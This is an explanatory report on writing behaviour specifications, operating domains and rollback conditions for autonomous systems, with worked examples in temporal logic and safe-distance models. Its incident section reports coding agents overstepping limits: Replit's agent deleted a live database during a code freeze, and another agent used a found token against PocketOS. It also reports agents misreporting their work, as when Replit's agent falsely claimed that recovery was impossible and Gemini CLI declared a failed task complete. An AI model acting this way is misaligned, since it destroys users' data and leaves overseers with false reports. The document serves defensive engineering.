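# Specifying expected behaviour and rollback conditions for autonomous systems

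## What a behaviour specification and a rollback condition are

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless vehicles and software agents, where a language model chooses which tools to use, such as a database or a payment service. A behaviour specification is a statement, written before deployment, of where the system may act, how it must behave and what happens if it does not. It includes rollback conditions, which are events or measurements, fixed in advance, that cause the operators or their software to reverse the system's actions or replace its current version with an earlier one.

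The approach draws heavily on Design by Contract, Bertrand Meyer's method for conventional software, in which the programmer states what must hold before a piece of code runs, after it runs, and throughout. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) adapts the method to agents, whose output can vary even when the input does not. Song is more concerned about maintenance, because most of what changes an agent's behaviour happens outside the team that owns it, for instance when a provider retires a model or another department revises a policy. Without a separate specification, the team has nothing to compare the new behaviour against.

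### The Replit incident

Replit is an online service where people build software by describing it to a coding agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run business-software companies, was using it to build an application. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent ran commands that deleted the live database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. According to SaaStr, the deletion removed 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

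When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July Lemkin posted that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

Lemkin did not post the exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack pointed out, so outsiders cannot check what wording the agent received. The agent also produced messages about having "panicked", but these are poor evidence of what caused the commands, because a language model will generate such an explanation when someone asks for one.

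The freeze was a written rule, given to the agent as text in a conversation. Nothing outside the agent stopped it from changing the database, which the development copy of the application shared with the live copy. On 20 July the agent broke the freeze again, in the first exchange of the day. With an enforced rule, a component that the agent does not control makes the forbidden action fail. If the agent's login had lacked permission to delete live records, the eleven warnings would have been unnecessary.

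Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes, only some of which restrict what the agent can do. One that does is the use of separate databases. According to Replit's current documentation, changes made during development do not directly modify live data. Giving the agent access to Replit's internal documentation makes it more likely to answer correctly about recovery but does not prevent deletions. Masad also promised a planning-only mode, in which users can talk to the agent without risk to their code. SaaStr doubted that this would truly enforce a freeze, but a mode that stops the agent from writing does enforce one while the user stays in it.

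Recovery from the incident had a similar gap. A working rollback already existed two months earlier, when *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) described a feature that restored both code and database to a checkpoint (a saved state that a system or its data can return to), typically from within the last seven days. Replit's quick-start guide at the time, quoted by The Stack, also listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts. But the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", Masad said in a statement reported by TechTarget, and in SaaStr's view the agent's false answer nearly prevented the recovery. Specifying a rollback means deciding beforehand which event calls for it, what it restores, how far back it reaches and who may start it, and putting this where the people on duty will find it without asking the agent.

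Users can easily misunderstand what a rollback restores. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now restores the development database only if the user selects an extra option, and restoring the production database requires a separate procedure. A user who relied on the 2025 guide, which said that a rollback includes the data, would now be mistaken.

Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the route by which it is sent. In April 2026 a coding agent found an access token on a user's machine and deleted a production database belonging to PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the account published by the hosting company, Railway, a deletion made through the web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while the same deletion sent through the programming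 interface took effect at once. PocketOS first heard that the data was unrecoverable, but Railway then recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

### The parts of a specification

The rest of this report uses two invented systems as examples. One is a driverless shuttle that carries passengers at up to 10 m/s (36 km/h) on a mapped route. The other is a purchasing agent built on a language model. It may order goods, pay for them and email suppliers, but it needs a person's approval for any purchase above $5,000.

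A specification begins with operating limits, the conditions the system's makers designed it for. Engineers who work on driverless vehicles call these limits the operational design domain, or ODD. The shuttle's ODD includes the mapped route but not streets missing from the map. The purchasing agent's limits concern tasks and tools more than places, and they include ordering office chairs but not editing the payroll.

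Within those limits, behaviour rules apply. A behaviour rule is one requirement, stated so that a record of what happened either meets it or breaks it. For example, "The shuttle's speed never exceeds 10 m/s" is a behaviour rule, but "The shuttle drives carefully" is not, since two people could look at the same journey and disagree about whether the shuttle drove carefully.

The specification then needs responses, which state what the system or its operators do when a rule is broken or conditions leave the ODD. Rollback conditions state when actions already taken should also be undone. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes rollbacks as mechanisms that help void or undo an agent's actions, and notes in a footnote that when a decision should be undone is a separate question. For the purchasing agent, one rollback condition might be that the finance team reverses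 any payment above $5,000 that leaves the account with no approval on record.

Published schemes divide the material in other ways. Song's "behavior contract" has five parts:

- the context, which covers the caller's authority and the evidence the agent must have
- the input that sets the agent to work
- the class of acceptable outcomes
- a procedure that grades what the agent did as a pass, a fail or indeterminate
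- an operating envelope, with limits on such things as cost and time

Song keeps rollback switches in separate engineering files that refer to the contract, so engineers can adjust an alert without reopening a document the business owner has approved. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) summarises Bhardwaj's earlier framework as putting recovery mechanisms inside the contract, with the preconditions and prohibitions. Song's arrangement is easier to maintain, but a business owner could approve the contract without seeing what would trigger a rollback. An organisation that adopts it should therefore have the owner approve those triggers as well.

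Monitors and safety cases both depend on the specification. A monitor is a separate program that reads the record of the system's behaviour while the system runs, and reports or blocks breaches of the specification's rules. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for the use stated in the specification.

### Stopping, falling back and undoing

People use "rollback" loosely for almost any way of backing out. The five responses below do different things, and an operator who orders the wrong one may leave the damage unrepaired.

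| Response | What it does | Shuttle | Purchasing agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | Ends the current activity | Brakes and stays where it is | Makes no further orders, payments or emails |
| Fallback | Switches to a simpler, safer behaviour | Drives slowly to the next safe stopping place and waits | Drafts orders for a person to send |
| Compensation | Offsets an earlier action that nobody can erase | The operator sends a taxi for a passenger whom the shuttle carried past their stop | Obtains a refund for a wrong payment |
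| Action rollback | Reverses the effects of actions already taken | Restores a route file that the shuttle's software overwrote | Restores a supplier's record that the agent overwrote |
| Version rollback | Replaces the current version of the system with an earlier one | The operator reinstalls the previous driving software | The operator reinstates the previous model, instructions and tool settings |

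A fallback aims to bring the system to a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it can safely remain, such as a vehicle stopped in a safe place. Stopping is not always enough, because a shuttle could brake to a halt somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of a junction.

Even careful authors sometimes use "rollback" to mean a fallback. In Song's worked example, an agent approves product reviews for publication, and a breach of the contract switches automatic publishing off. Song calls this a "fail-closed rollback", but it is a fallback as this report uses the term, because the reviews already published stay up and the version that approved them stays installed.

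*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) defines a fuller set of options for an agent facing a consequential step. The agent's controller can run a component, check the evidence, retry the step, switch to another component, escalate to a person, defer while holding a safe state, release the action, or stop. None of these options reverses an action, which is reasonable in a scheme about permission to act. But an operator who relied on this list alone would have no plan for undoing an action already taken.

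Some actions cannot be reversed. Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the example of a misdirected email that the recipient has already read. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a manager at the data-security company Rubrik gives a similar warning about bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems. For these actions, the specification can provide for compensation or require approval beforehand, which is one reason for the purchasing agent's $5,000 threshold.

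Action rollback and version rollback are also independent. If the purchasing agent's new version starts paying invoices twice, reinstating the old version stops the double payments, but the operator still has to recover the extra money. If the operator recovers the money but leaves the new version running, it can pay twice again. Lemkin's recovery was an action rollback. It restored the data but didn't change the agent, which broke the freeze again the day after he reported the recovery. A version rollback requires a known-good version, meaning an earlier version that is kept ready to run and whose behaviour the operator has already accepted.

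### Traces, safety and liveness

Deciding whether a system broke a rule requires a trace, which is the time-ordered record of the system's states and actions. If the shuttle's trace shows 9.7 m/s at 14:02:10, 9.9 m/s a second later and 10.4 m/s a second after that, it establishes that the shuttle broke its speed rule at 14:02:12. An agent's trace holds its tool calls, and Song also includes what each tool returned.

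The returned results matter because an agent's own account of events can be wrong. Vanlightly retells a user's report about Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands. The user asked it to move some files into a new folder. The agent's command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. Each "move" into the missing folder then destroyed a file. The agent declared this stage complete, but a trace that included the failed command would have shown that it was wrong.

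Rules about traces come in two basic kinds, which computer scientists call safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. "The shuttle's speed never exceeds 10 m/s" is a safety property. "The shuttle eventually reaches every stop that a passenger requests" is a liveness property. ("Safety" is a technical term here. A rule about stationery orders can be a safety property.)

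Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formally defined the distinction between safety and liveness properties. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program ends, and a property P as the set of permitted sequences. P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that makes the whole sequence a member of P. A safety violation therefore happens at an identifiable point and can't be repaired by anything that follows, whereas a liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite beginning.

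A monitor can report the moment a safety property fails, and a rollback condition can refer to that moment. The rollback may repair the consequences, but the trace still breaks the rule. Lemkin got his records back, for example, but the agent had still broken the freeze. A monitor can never report a breach of a pure liveness property, because a shuttle that has ignored a request for three hours might still arrive. The usual remedy is to add a deadline. "The shuttle reaches a requested stop within a stated time" is a safety property because any breach happens at a definite moment.

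Specifications still need rules that require progress, because a system that does nothing violates no prohibitions. A shuttle that never leaves the depot, for example, never exceeds its speed limit. Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020) says that an idle system satisfies every safety property. That is slightly too strong, since the same article counts deadlines as safety properties and an idle system misses its deadlines.

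Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so specification writers can split a compound rule into these two parts. Suppose the purchasing agent may send a supplier an order above $5,000 only after a person approves it, and must eventually send every approved order. The first requirement is a safety property, which a monitor can check when the agent tries to send an order. The second is a liveness property, and the writer must add a time limit before anyone can say that the agent has broken it.

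## Declaring where and when the system may operate

The term operational design domain (ODD) was first used for road vehicles. SAE International, an engineering association that publishes vehicle standards, first issued J3016 in January 2014. The document sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). The April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines an ODD as the conditions in which the makers specifically designed a system or one of its features to operate. These can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself only within its ODD, for example in one district or in certain weather, while a Level 5 vehicle can drive itself in any conditions a human driver could manage.

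An ODD describes the system. ISO 34503, the standard for writing ODDs (ISO, 2023), has separate terms for the surroundings. The target operational domain is the conditions in the place where the vehicle will work, and the current operational domain is the conditions around it now. The vehicle leaves its ODD when the current conditions fall outside that ODD. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) adds that every change to the sensors or the design changes the ODD. If the shuttle's operator fits a cheaper rain gauge, the ODD may shrink even though the route and the climate are the same.

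### The attributes of an ODD

The classification in ISO 34503 comes from a British specification, PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), which sorts the attributes of an ODD into three groups.

| Group | What it covers | An entry for the shuttle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenery | Whatever stays in place: zones, road types and surfaces, junctions, bridges, tunnels, roadworks | The mapped route only |
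| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, light, data and positioning signals | Rain up to 10 mm/h |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users, and the vehicle's own speed | Own speed up to 10 m/s |

Speed is unusual in this list because the shuttle controls it, so 10 m/s is both an operating limit and a behaviour rule. Exceeding it is a fault in the shuttle's behaviour, whereas heavy rain can take the shuttle out of its ODD even when the shuttle is working correctly.

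Writers can choose how much detail to give, but a general entry commits the system to handling every subtype. Under Khastgir's scheme, an ODD that permits roundabouts without further detail also permits mini-roundabouts and double roundabouts, with or without traffic lights.

### Listing what is permitted or what is excluded

Nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, so an ODD needs a default for whatever it leaves out. ASAM, an association of car makers, suppliers and research institutes that publishes standards for vehicle testing, describes two defaults in its concept paper for OpenODD, a computer-readable format for ODDs. Anything the ODD does not mention is outside it in restrictive mode and inside it in permissive mode.

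ASAM recommends restrictive mode as the overall default. Suppose a water main bursts and floods part of the shuttle's route, and the ODD has no entry for standing water. In permissive mode the shuttle may drive on, and in restrictive mode it may not. Restrictive mode fits the J3016 definition better, because makers cannot have specifically designed a vehicle for something they never foresaw. But even in restrictive mode, a shuttle that cannot detect standing water will drive into it.

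ASAM calls a list of permitted roads restrictive, because it rules out every other road. The term is easy to confuse with "permissive", since the list states what is allowed.

Most real ODDs also need exceptions. One of Khastgir's examples permits motorways except in rain. Khastgir notes that a table of yes-or-no answers may not capture this kind of dependency, but a written sentence can. ASAM (2025) has since released OpenODD 1.0.0, which lets engineers write inclusion and exclusion rules that software can read. In either mode, the concept paper recommends stating numerical limits explicitly. A permissive ODD with no entry for lane width would admit lanes 1.5 m wide, which are probably too narrow for an ordinary car.

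### Measuring, sensing and anticipating

A usable entry gives a quantity, a unit and a limit, so that any situation falls either inside or outside it. The example given for *operational design domain* in ISO/TS 14812, a vocabulary for transport systems, does not do this. It describes a system for freeways "in low-speed traffic, under fair weather conditions", and two engineers could easily disagree about whether drizzle counts as fair weather.

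Even a numerical limit can be ambiguous. Khastgir requires writers to state rainfall in millimetres per hour, together with the period and area over which they measured it. If rain falls at 60 mm/h for one minute and then stops for nine, the ten-minute average is 6 mm/h. A vehicle with a limit of 10 mm/h would be inside its ODD by that average, even though the rain was six times the limit for one minute. One of the examples in PAS 1883 itself, from a trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, permits rain "up to 10 mm/h" without specifying a period or area.

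The system, or someone supervising it, must also be able to sense the condition. Khastgir grades snowfall by how far a person can see, with heavy snow meaning less than 0.5 km. A dispatcher can use that definition, but a vehicle needs a way to estimate visibility, and human visibility translates directly only to visible-light sensors. ISO 34503 does not cover monitoring requirements, so an ODD could conform to the standard and still contain an entry that the vehicle cannot check.

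The measurement can come from outside the vehicle. In the NDS Association's map format, a server evaluates the conditions and marks each road or lane as allowed or prohibited, and the vehicle reads the mark. The vehicle depends on its data connection, so the ODD should state how old a mark may be before the vehicle ignores it.

Sensing the listed conditions may not be enough for components that learned from examples. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies its methods to aircraft that land by camera, notes that the limits engineers set for a whole system do not always match the range of data that matters to its learned components. Rain at 5 mm/h is well inside the shuttle's ODD, but low sun on a wet road might still produce camera images unlike any in the training data.

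Finally, the system needs to anticipate the boundary, because reaching a safe stopping place takes time. The shuttle can easily calculate when it will reach the end of the mapped route or the close of service. Rain is harder to predict, especially showers, which Khastgir describes as potentially very intense. A sudden shower could exceed the limit before the shuttle finds somewhere to stop, so its makers should check that the fallback works in rain somewhat heavier than the ODD allows.

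### What EU law requires at the boundary

In the EU, sensing and anticipation are legal requirements for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of their driving systems, including those of shuttles that carry passengers in a predefined area or on a predefined route. Under Annex II, point 3, the driving system must:

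- recognise the conditions and boundaries of its ODD
- determine whether the conditions for switching it on hold
- detect and respond when an ODD condition does not hold, or stops holding
- anticipate exits from the ODD
- on reaching a boundary, perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (one that stops the vehicle in a safe condition) and warn the on-board or remote operator, if there is one

The manufacturer sets the operational design domain (ODD). The system must recognise conditions that include precipitation, time of day, light intensity, fog and mist, road and lane markings, road category and, where it applies, geographical area. The regulation does not set a limit for rainfall.

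The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026 and follows an amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The amendment left Annex II, including point 3, unchanged but added an Annex V for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. If such a car only appears to leave its ODD, for instance through a temporary positioning error, it may continue as soon as the system confirms that it is still inside. Point 3 contains no similar allowance for a shuttle on the road, so the shuttle's makers have to allow for sensor error when they choose their thresholds.

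### The shuttle's rain limit

A full entry for rain might read:

> Rainfall is at most 10 mm/h, averaged over one minute at the shuttle's roof gauge. The gauge's error is at most 2 mm/h. The shuttle leaves service when the gauge reads 8 mm/h or more, and returns only when it reads below 6 mm/h. A missing reading counts as a reading above 8 mm/h.

The limit of 10 mm/h applies to the actual rain, but the shuttle relies on a gauge that can be wrong by 2 mm/h in either direction. A reading of 8 could therefore mean anything from 6 to 10. Setting the exit threshold at 10 − 2 = 8 mm/h ensures that the shuttle begins to leave service by the time the actual rain reaches the limit, but it will sometimes leave when the actual rain is only 6 mm/h. A gauge with an error of 1 mm/h would allow an exit threshold of 9.

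The return threshold is below 8 so that the shuttle doesn't keep switching in and out of service when the reading hovers around 8. The lower threshold isn't needed to keep the shuttle inside its ODD, because by the same arithmetic any reading below 8 means that the actual rain is below 10. Engineers call the use of separate thresholds hysteresis, and household thermostats use it too.

| Time | Gauge reading (mm/h) | One threshold, at 8 | Leave at 8, return below 6 |
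| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14:00 | 7.6 | In service | In service |
| 14:05 | 8.1 | Out | Out |
| 14:10 | 7.7 | In service | Out |
| 14:15 | 8.2 | Out | Out |
| 14:20 | 7.1 | In service | Out |
| 14:25 | 5.8 | In service | In service |

The single threshold produces four changes in 25 minutes, while the pair produces two. With the single threshold, passengers would board at 14:10 only to stop again five minutes later. The lower threshold also leaves some room for the weather to worsen, because a reading below 6 mm/h means the actual rain is below 8 mm/h and can increase by 2 mm/h before it reaches the limit.

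Under the EU regulation, a vehicle that has stopped in a minimal risk condition may leave it only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. The regulation gives no figure for returning to service. A drop from 8.1 to 7.7 in five minutes is weak evidence that a shower is over.

These thresholds don't remove the switching entirely. If the actual rain is steady at 7 mm/h, the gauge may read anything from 5 to 9, so error alone could push the reading past both thresholds. Letting the shuttle return only below 4 would rule this out, because the gap would then be twice the error, but the shuttle would wait longer after every shower. A remedy with a shorter wait is to require several minutes of readings below 6.

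This assumes that 2 mm/h is the largest possible error. If it were one standard deviation of a normally distributed error, the gauge would read below 8 about 16% of the time when the actual rain was exactly 10, and the shuttle would keep driving even though the rain had reached its limit.

Operating experience may later justify different limits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes using decision trees, a simple machine-learning method, to refine ODD limits from operating data. Adopting a learned limit still changes the specification, so a person should approve it before the shuttle uses it.

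### Operating limits for the purchasing agent

The road standards need some adaptation for other kinds of work. In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) found that existing ODD schemes did not suit farm machines, which drive in order to carry out a task, such as threshing or seeding, with its own demands on speed and timing. They added a layer that describes this working process. An ODD for a purchasing agent would consist almost entirely of that layer.

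The Australian Government's technical standard for public agencies includes something close to an ODD for software agents. Agencies must give each agent its own identity and allow it to access only the information and tools it needs. They should list those tools, specify how the agent can use them, and maintain approvals for high-impact ones. The limits for the purchasing agent might be as follows.

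| Limit | Entry | What checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Place an order, pay an invoice, email a supplier | The software that carries out the agent's tool calls |
| Accounts | The office-supplies account | The bank |
| Suppliers | Those on the finance team's list | The ordering system |
| Sums | Up to $5,000 per purchase, or more with a person's approval on record | The payment service |
| Hours | Weekdays from 08:00 to 18:00 | The software that carries out the agent's tool calls |

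These entries are easier to measure than rain. A purchase is either above $5,000 or not, with no sensor error to allow for, so the agent doesn't need a second threshold. It can safely make a $4,000 purchase a second after the payment service refuses one of $6,000.

The agent also reaches most of its limits through its own actions, whereas the shuttle can reach a limit because the weather changes. Another component can therefore enforce most of the agent's limits as permissions, as when a payment service refuses a payment. Replit's code freeze lacked this kind of enforcement. Operating hours are an exception because they end regardless of what the agent does. An agent that starts an order at 17:59 might leave it half-finished at 18:00, so the entry should set the cutoff for new orders a little before 18:00.

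The shuttle analogy is weaker where the difficulty lies in the content of the work. Suppose a thief takes over an approved supplier's email account and sends the agent a $3,000 invoice with new bank details. The tool, account, supplier, amount and hour are all within limits, and the agent pays the thief. The writer can add an entry requiring known bank details, but no list will cover every misleading message. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* observes that engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain. This applies to language models that read suppliers' emails as well as to camera-based systems that detect runways.

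Limits on single actions also miss combinations. The agent could split a $6,000 purchase into two orders of $3,000, for example, and neither would need approval. A second limit, on the total for each supplier in a week, would catch this.

How much a list of approved tools restricts an agent depends on how narrow the tools are. A tool for placing orders takes a supplier, an item and a sum, and software can check each against a list. A tool that runs any command has no such fields, so a restrictive list that includes it is permissive in practice, however short. Stray credentials also let an agent do more than the list suggests. For example, a list of approved tools would not have included the token that the coding agent used against PocketOS. Developers can choose narrow tools and remove spare credentials to create measurable boundaries where the environment has none. Behaviour rules and human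 approval are still needed for questions such as whether an invoice is genuine.

### Excluding the hard cases

Since the manufacturer sets the ODD, it can leave out whatever its system does badly. A shuttle that runs only on dry days between ten and noon could build an excellent safety record without ever operating in the conditions in which passengers most need it. The EU regulation does little to prevent this. It requires the system to recognise rain but lets the manufacturer set the rainfall limit at zero. Its test of unreasonable risk compares the vehicle with manually driven ones in comparable situations within the ODD, so a narrower ODD makes the comparison easier.

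Exclusions make the vehicle less useful, however, because it must stop when it meets an excluded condition. If a manufacturer rules out rain, its shuttle must stop whenever it rains. The regulation requires the system to cope with all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios within the ODD, so a manufacturer that includes a junction must also deal with obstacles that suddenly appear there. A narrow ODD can also be prudent. Khastgir expects developers to start with a limited set of conditions and widen it as they go.

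That drawback deters a manufacturer only if someone compares the ODD with the place where the vehicle will work. ASAM's concept paper gives the example of an imaginary city that expects heavy traffic, cyclists, fog and snow. The vehicle can handle medium traffic at most, and no cyclists, fog or snow, so it may not drive itself there. Its top speed of 50 km/h is acceptable as long as it can cope with other traffic moving at up to 60 km/h. According to ISO 34503, a city council can write its own ODD when it buys a transport service. The council then decides which hard cases matter, and the manufacturer has to handle them or lose the contract. EU member states also keep the right to regulate where and how safely these vehicles operate.

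Without such a buyer or authority, a safety record is hard to interpret unless it includes the time spent outside the ODD. Two shuttles might each complete 1,000 scheduled hours without a collision, but if one was out of service for 20 of those hours and the other for 600, the second shuttle's record is much weaker evidence of safety. The purchasing agent's record needs a similar figure. If the agent passes every difficult invoice to a person, its error rate covers only the easy ones, so the finance team should read that rate alongside the share of invoices it passed on.

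## Writing expected behaviour as rules that can be checked

The purchasing agent's limits let it pay more than $5,000 if a person's approval is on record. They don't specify whether an approval covers one invoice or many, or whether the agent can use it twice. Anyone writing the requirement as a formula has to answer these questions, because a program can't check a trace against a rule that leaves them open.

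### An approval rule, step by step

Suppose the finance manager writes, "No payment above $5,000 unless approval came earlier." This rule concerns the order of events in the agent's trace, such as *pay* and *approve*. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for such rules that adds operators for time to the ordinary connectives ("and", "not", "if ... then").

| Operator | Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
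| Always | □ | At this step and every later one |
| Eventually | ◇ | At this step or some later one |
| Until | U | One condition holds at every step until another does, and the other does come to hold |
| Previously | ◇⁻ | At some earlier step |

The basic version of LTL looks only forwards, and "previously" belongs to a common extension. With it, a first attempt at the rule is short:

> □ (pay more than $5,000 → ◇⁻ approve)

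In words, whenever the agent pays more than $5,000, someone has previously approved. But approved what? Under this formula, one approval in January would permit every large payment for the rest of the year. The writer can fix this by attaching an invoice x and a sum m to both events:

> □ (pay(x, m) and m > $5,000 → ◇⁻ approve(x, m))

The two versions give different verdicts on the same morning's work.

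| Time | Event | First attempt | With invoice and sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | A manager approves $6,000 for invoice 17 | | |
| 09:05 | The agent pays $6,000 on invoice 17 | Pass | Pass |
| 09:20 | The agent pays $7,500 on invoice 18 | Pass | Breach |
| 09:30 | A manager approves $7,500 for invoice 18 | | |
| 09:40 | The agent pays $6,000 on invoice 17 again | Pass | Pass |

The approval at 09:30 doesn't undo the violation at 09:20, because the rule is a safety property. The duplicate payment at 09:40 satisfies both versions of the rule, because an approval for invoice 17 came earlier. Another rule is needed to catch it: after paying an invoice, the agent does not pay it again until someone approves it again.

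The operator U is slightly too strong here because it requires the new approval to happen eventually. Under U, every invoice that the agent correctly paid once and nobody approved again would count as a breach. Logicians therefore also use a "weak until", which lets the prohibition last forever if the approval never comes.

The "eventually" operator (◇) covers the opposite failure, in which the agent never pays. The formula □ (approve(x, m) → ◇ pay(x, m)) requires a payment after every approval. Because this is a liveness property, it still needs a deadline.

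A rule's logical operators cannot define what counts as an *approve* event. If the software records one whenever the word "approved" appears in the agent's conversation, a supplier could approve its own invoice by email. The event should come from an approval system that the agent can read from but not write to.

### How close a trace came to a breach

The shuttle must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Suppose its makers first define this as a gap of at least 15 m. LTL can express "always", but it gives only a pass or fail verdict and measures time in steps instead of seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a related notation for measured quantities that change over time. Its operators have time windows, as in "always, from 0 to 4 seconds, the gap is at least 15 m".

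STL also gives each trace a robustness value, which measures how far the trace is from breaking the rule or, if negative, how badly the trace breaks it. For the rule "the gap is at least 15 m", the margin at any moment is the gap in metres minus 15. If the rule must always hold during a window, the robustness value is the smallest margin in that window.

| Second | Gap on journey A | Margin | Gap on journey B | Margin |
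| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21.0 m | +6.0 | 20.0 m | +5.0 |
| 1 | 18.0 m | +3.0 | 17.0 m | +2.0 |
| 2 | 16.2 m | +1.2 | 14.4 m | −0.6 |
| 3 | 17.0 m | +2.0 | 16.0 m | +1.0 |
| 4 | 20.0 m | +5.0 | 19.0 m | +4.0 |
| Robustness | | **+1.2** | | **−0.6** |

Journey A would still have complied if every gap had been up to 1.2 m shorter. If the shuttle's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5 m, a robustness of +1.2 is enough to show that the shuttle complied at every reading on journey A, but +0.3 would not be.

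"Eventually" takes the largest margin instead. Suppose a car cuts in 9 m ahead of the shuttle, and the rule allows three seconds to restore the 15 m gap. If the gap is 11 m, 13.5 m and 15.8 m after one, two and three seconds, the largest margin is 15.8 − 15, so the robustness is +0.8 and the shuttle has complied.

Robustness can mislead in at least two ways. First, it depends only on the worst moment, so a shuttle that is 0.6 m too close for one second gets the same score as one that is 0.6 m too close for ten minutes. Second, when a rule joins two requirements with "and", STL takes the smaller margin even if the units differ. Margins of 1.2 m and 0.3 m/s give a score of 0.3, which means little unless the writer has first put both on a common scale.

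### The safe following distance

A fixed distance of 15 m is a poor rule because the distance a vehicle needs depends on its speed and that of the vehicle ahead. At Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua derived a better rule in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). In their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), they interpret the legal duty to take "reasonable care" as a set of formulas.

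In RSS, a following distance is safe if the rear vehicle can avoid a collision in a defined worst case. The vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear vehicle keeps accelerating until it has had time to respond, and then brakes only as hard as the model requires. The minimum safe distance d is:

> d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

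| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v | Speed of the rear vehicle | 20 m/s |
| u | Speed of the vehicle ahead | 20 m/s |
| t | Response time of the rear vehicle | 0.5 s |
| a | Its greatest acceleration during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b | The least braking it then applies | 4 m/s² |
| B | The hardest braking by the vehicle ahead | 8 m/s² |

During its response time, the rear vehicle covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m, plus 0.25 m because it is accelerating. It is then moving at 21 m/s and needs 21² / 8 = 55.125 m to stop. The vehicle ahead stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m.

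The shuttle never exceeds 10 m/s, so it needs less room. At that speed, with the same response time, acceleration and braking, it needs 14.1 m behind a car moving at the same speed, 18.8 m behind a car doing 5 m/s, and 20.4 m behind a stationary one. In a queue moving at 2 m/s, 2.1 m is enough. The fixed 15 m was too short at 10 m/s behind a slow or stationary car, and far too long in a queue. The makers can keep the STL rule and replace the 15 m with d, recalculated at every moment.

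RSS also defines what a vehicle must do when the gap becomes unsafe. During the response time, it may accelerate at no more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that on a single-lane road, a vehicle that always responds this way never hits the one ahead. The gap must shrink to d before any collision, and d is defined to be large enough for the response to prevent a collision even in the worst case. The same argument applies each time the gap shrinks again.

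The single lane matters because a car that cuts in can leave too little room from the start. RSS has a separate rule against cutting in recklessly. It also treats vehicles approaching each other in one lane separately, because both have to stop. With the same figures, two vehicles travelling at 10 m/s need 20.4 m each, or about 40.8 m in total. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying RSS, also has separate theorems for vehicles moving in the same direction and in opposite directions.

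### Assumptions and guarantees

The proof depends on the vehicle ahead never braking harder than B and never reversing. If it brakes at 10 m/s² in the 20 m/s example, it stops in 20 m instead of 25 m. In the worst case, the rear vehicle then hits it at about 6 m/s, despite having kept the full 40.4 m and responded exactly as RSS requires.

Setting B higher covers more cases but lengthens the gap. With no limit on B, the formula treats every moving vehicle as if it were stationary, and the safe distance at 20 m/s rises to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent normal traffic flow, and want regulators to choose the values.

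Engineers often write such a rule in two parts, an assumption about the surroundings and a guarantee about the system. For the shuttle, the assumption is that no vehicle ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s² or reverses, and the guarantee is that the shuttle never runs into one from behind. With the two parts written separately, investigators can check from the trace which one failed after a collision. The separation also makes it easier to spot rules that guarantee very little. If the makers had assumed that the vehicle ahead never brakes, the guarantee could be true under that assumption and still be useless on a real road.

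A software agent can have assumptions and guarantees for each action. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, describes an action by its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its postconditions, the changes it should produce. For a payment, the preconditions might be that the invoice matches an order and is unpaid, and the postcondition might be that the bank shows the payment. The agent logs whether each action produced its expected result. Each action has its own failure threshold, because some actions fail more often than others for reasons outside the agent's control.

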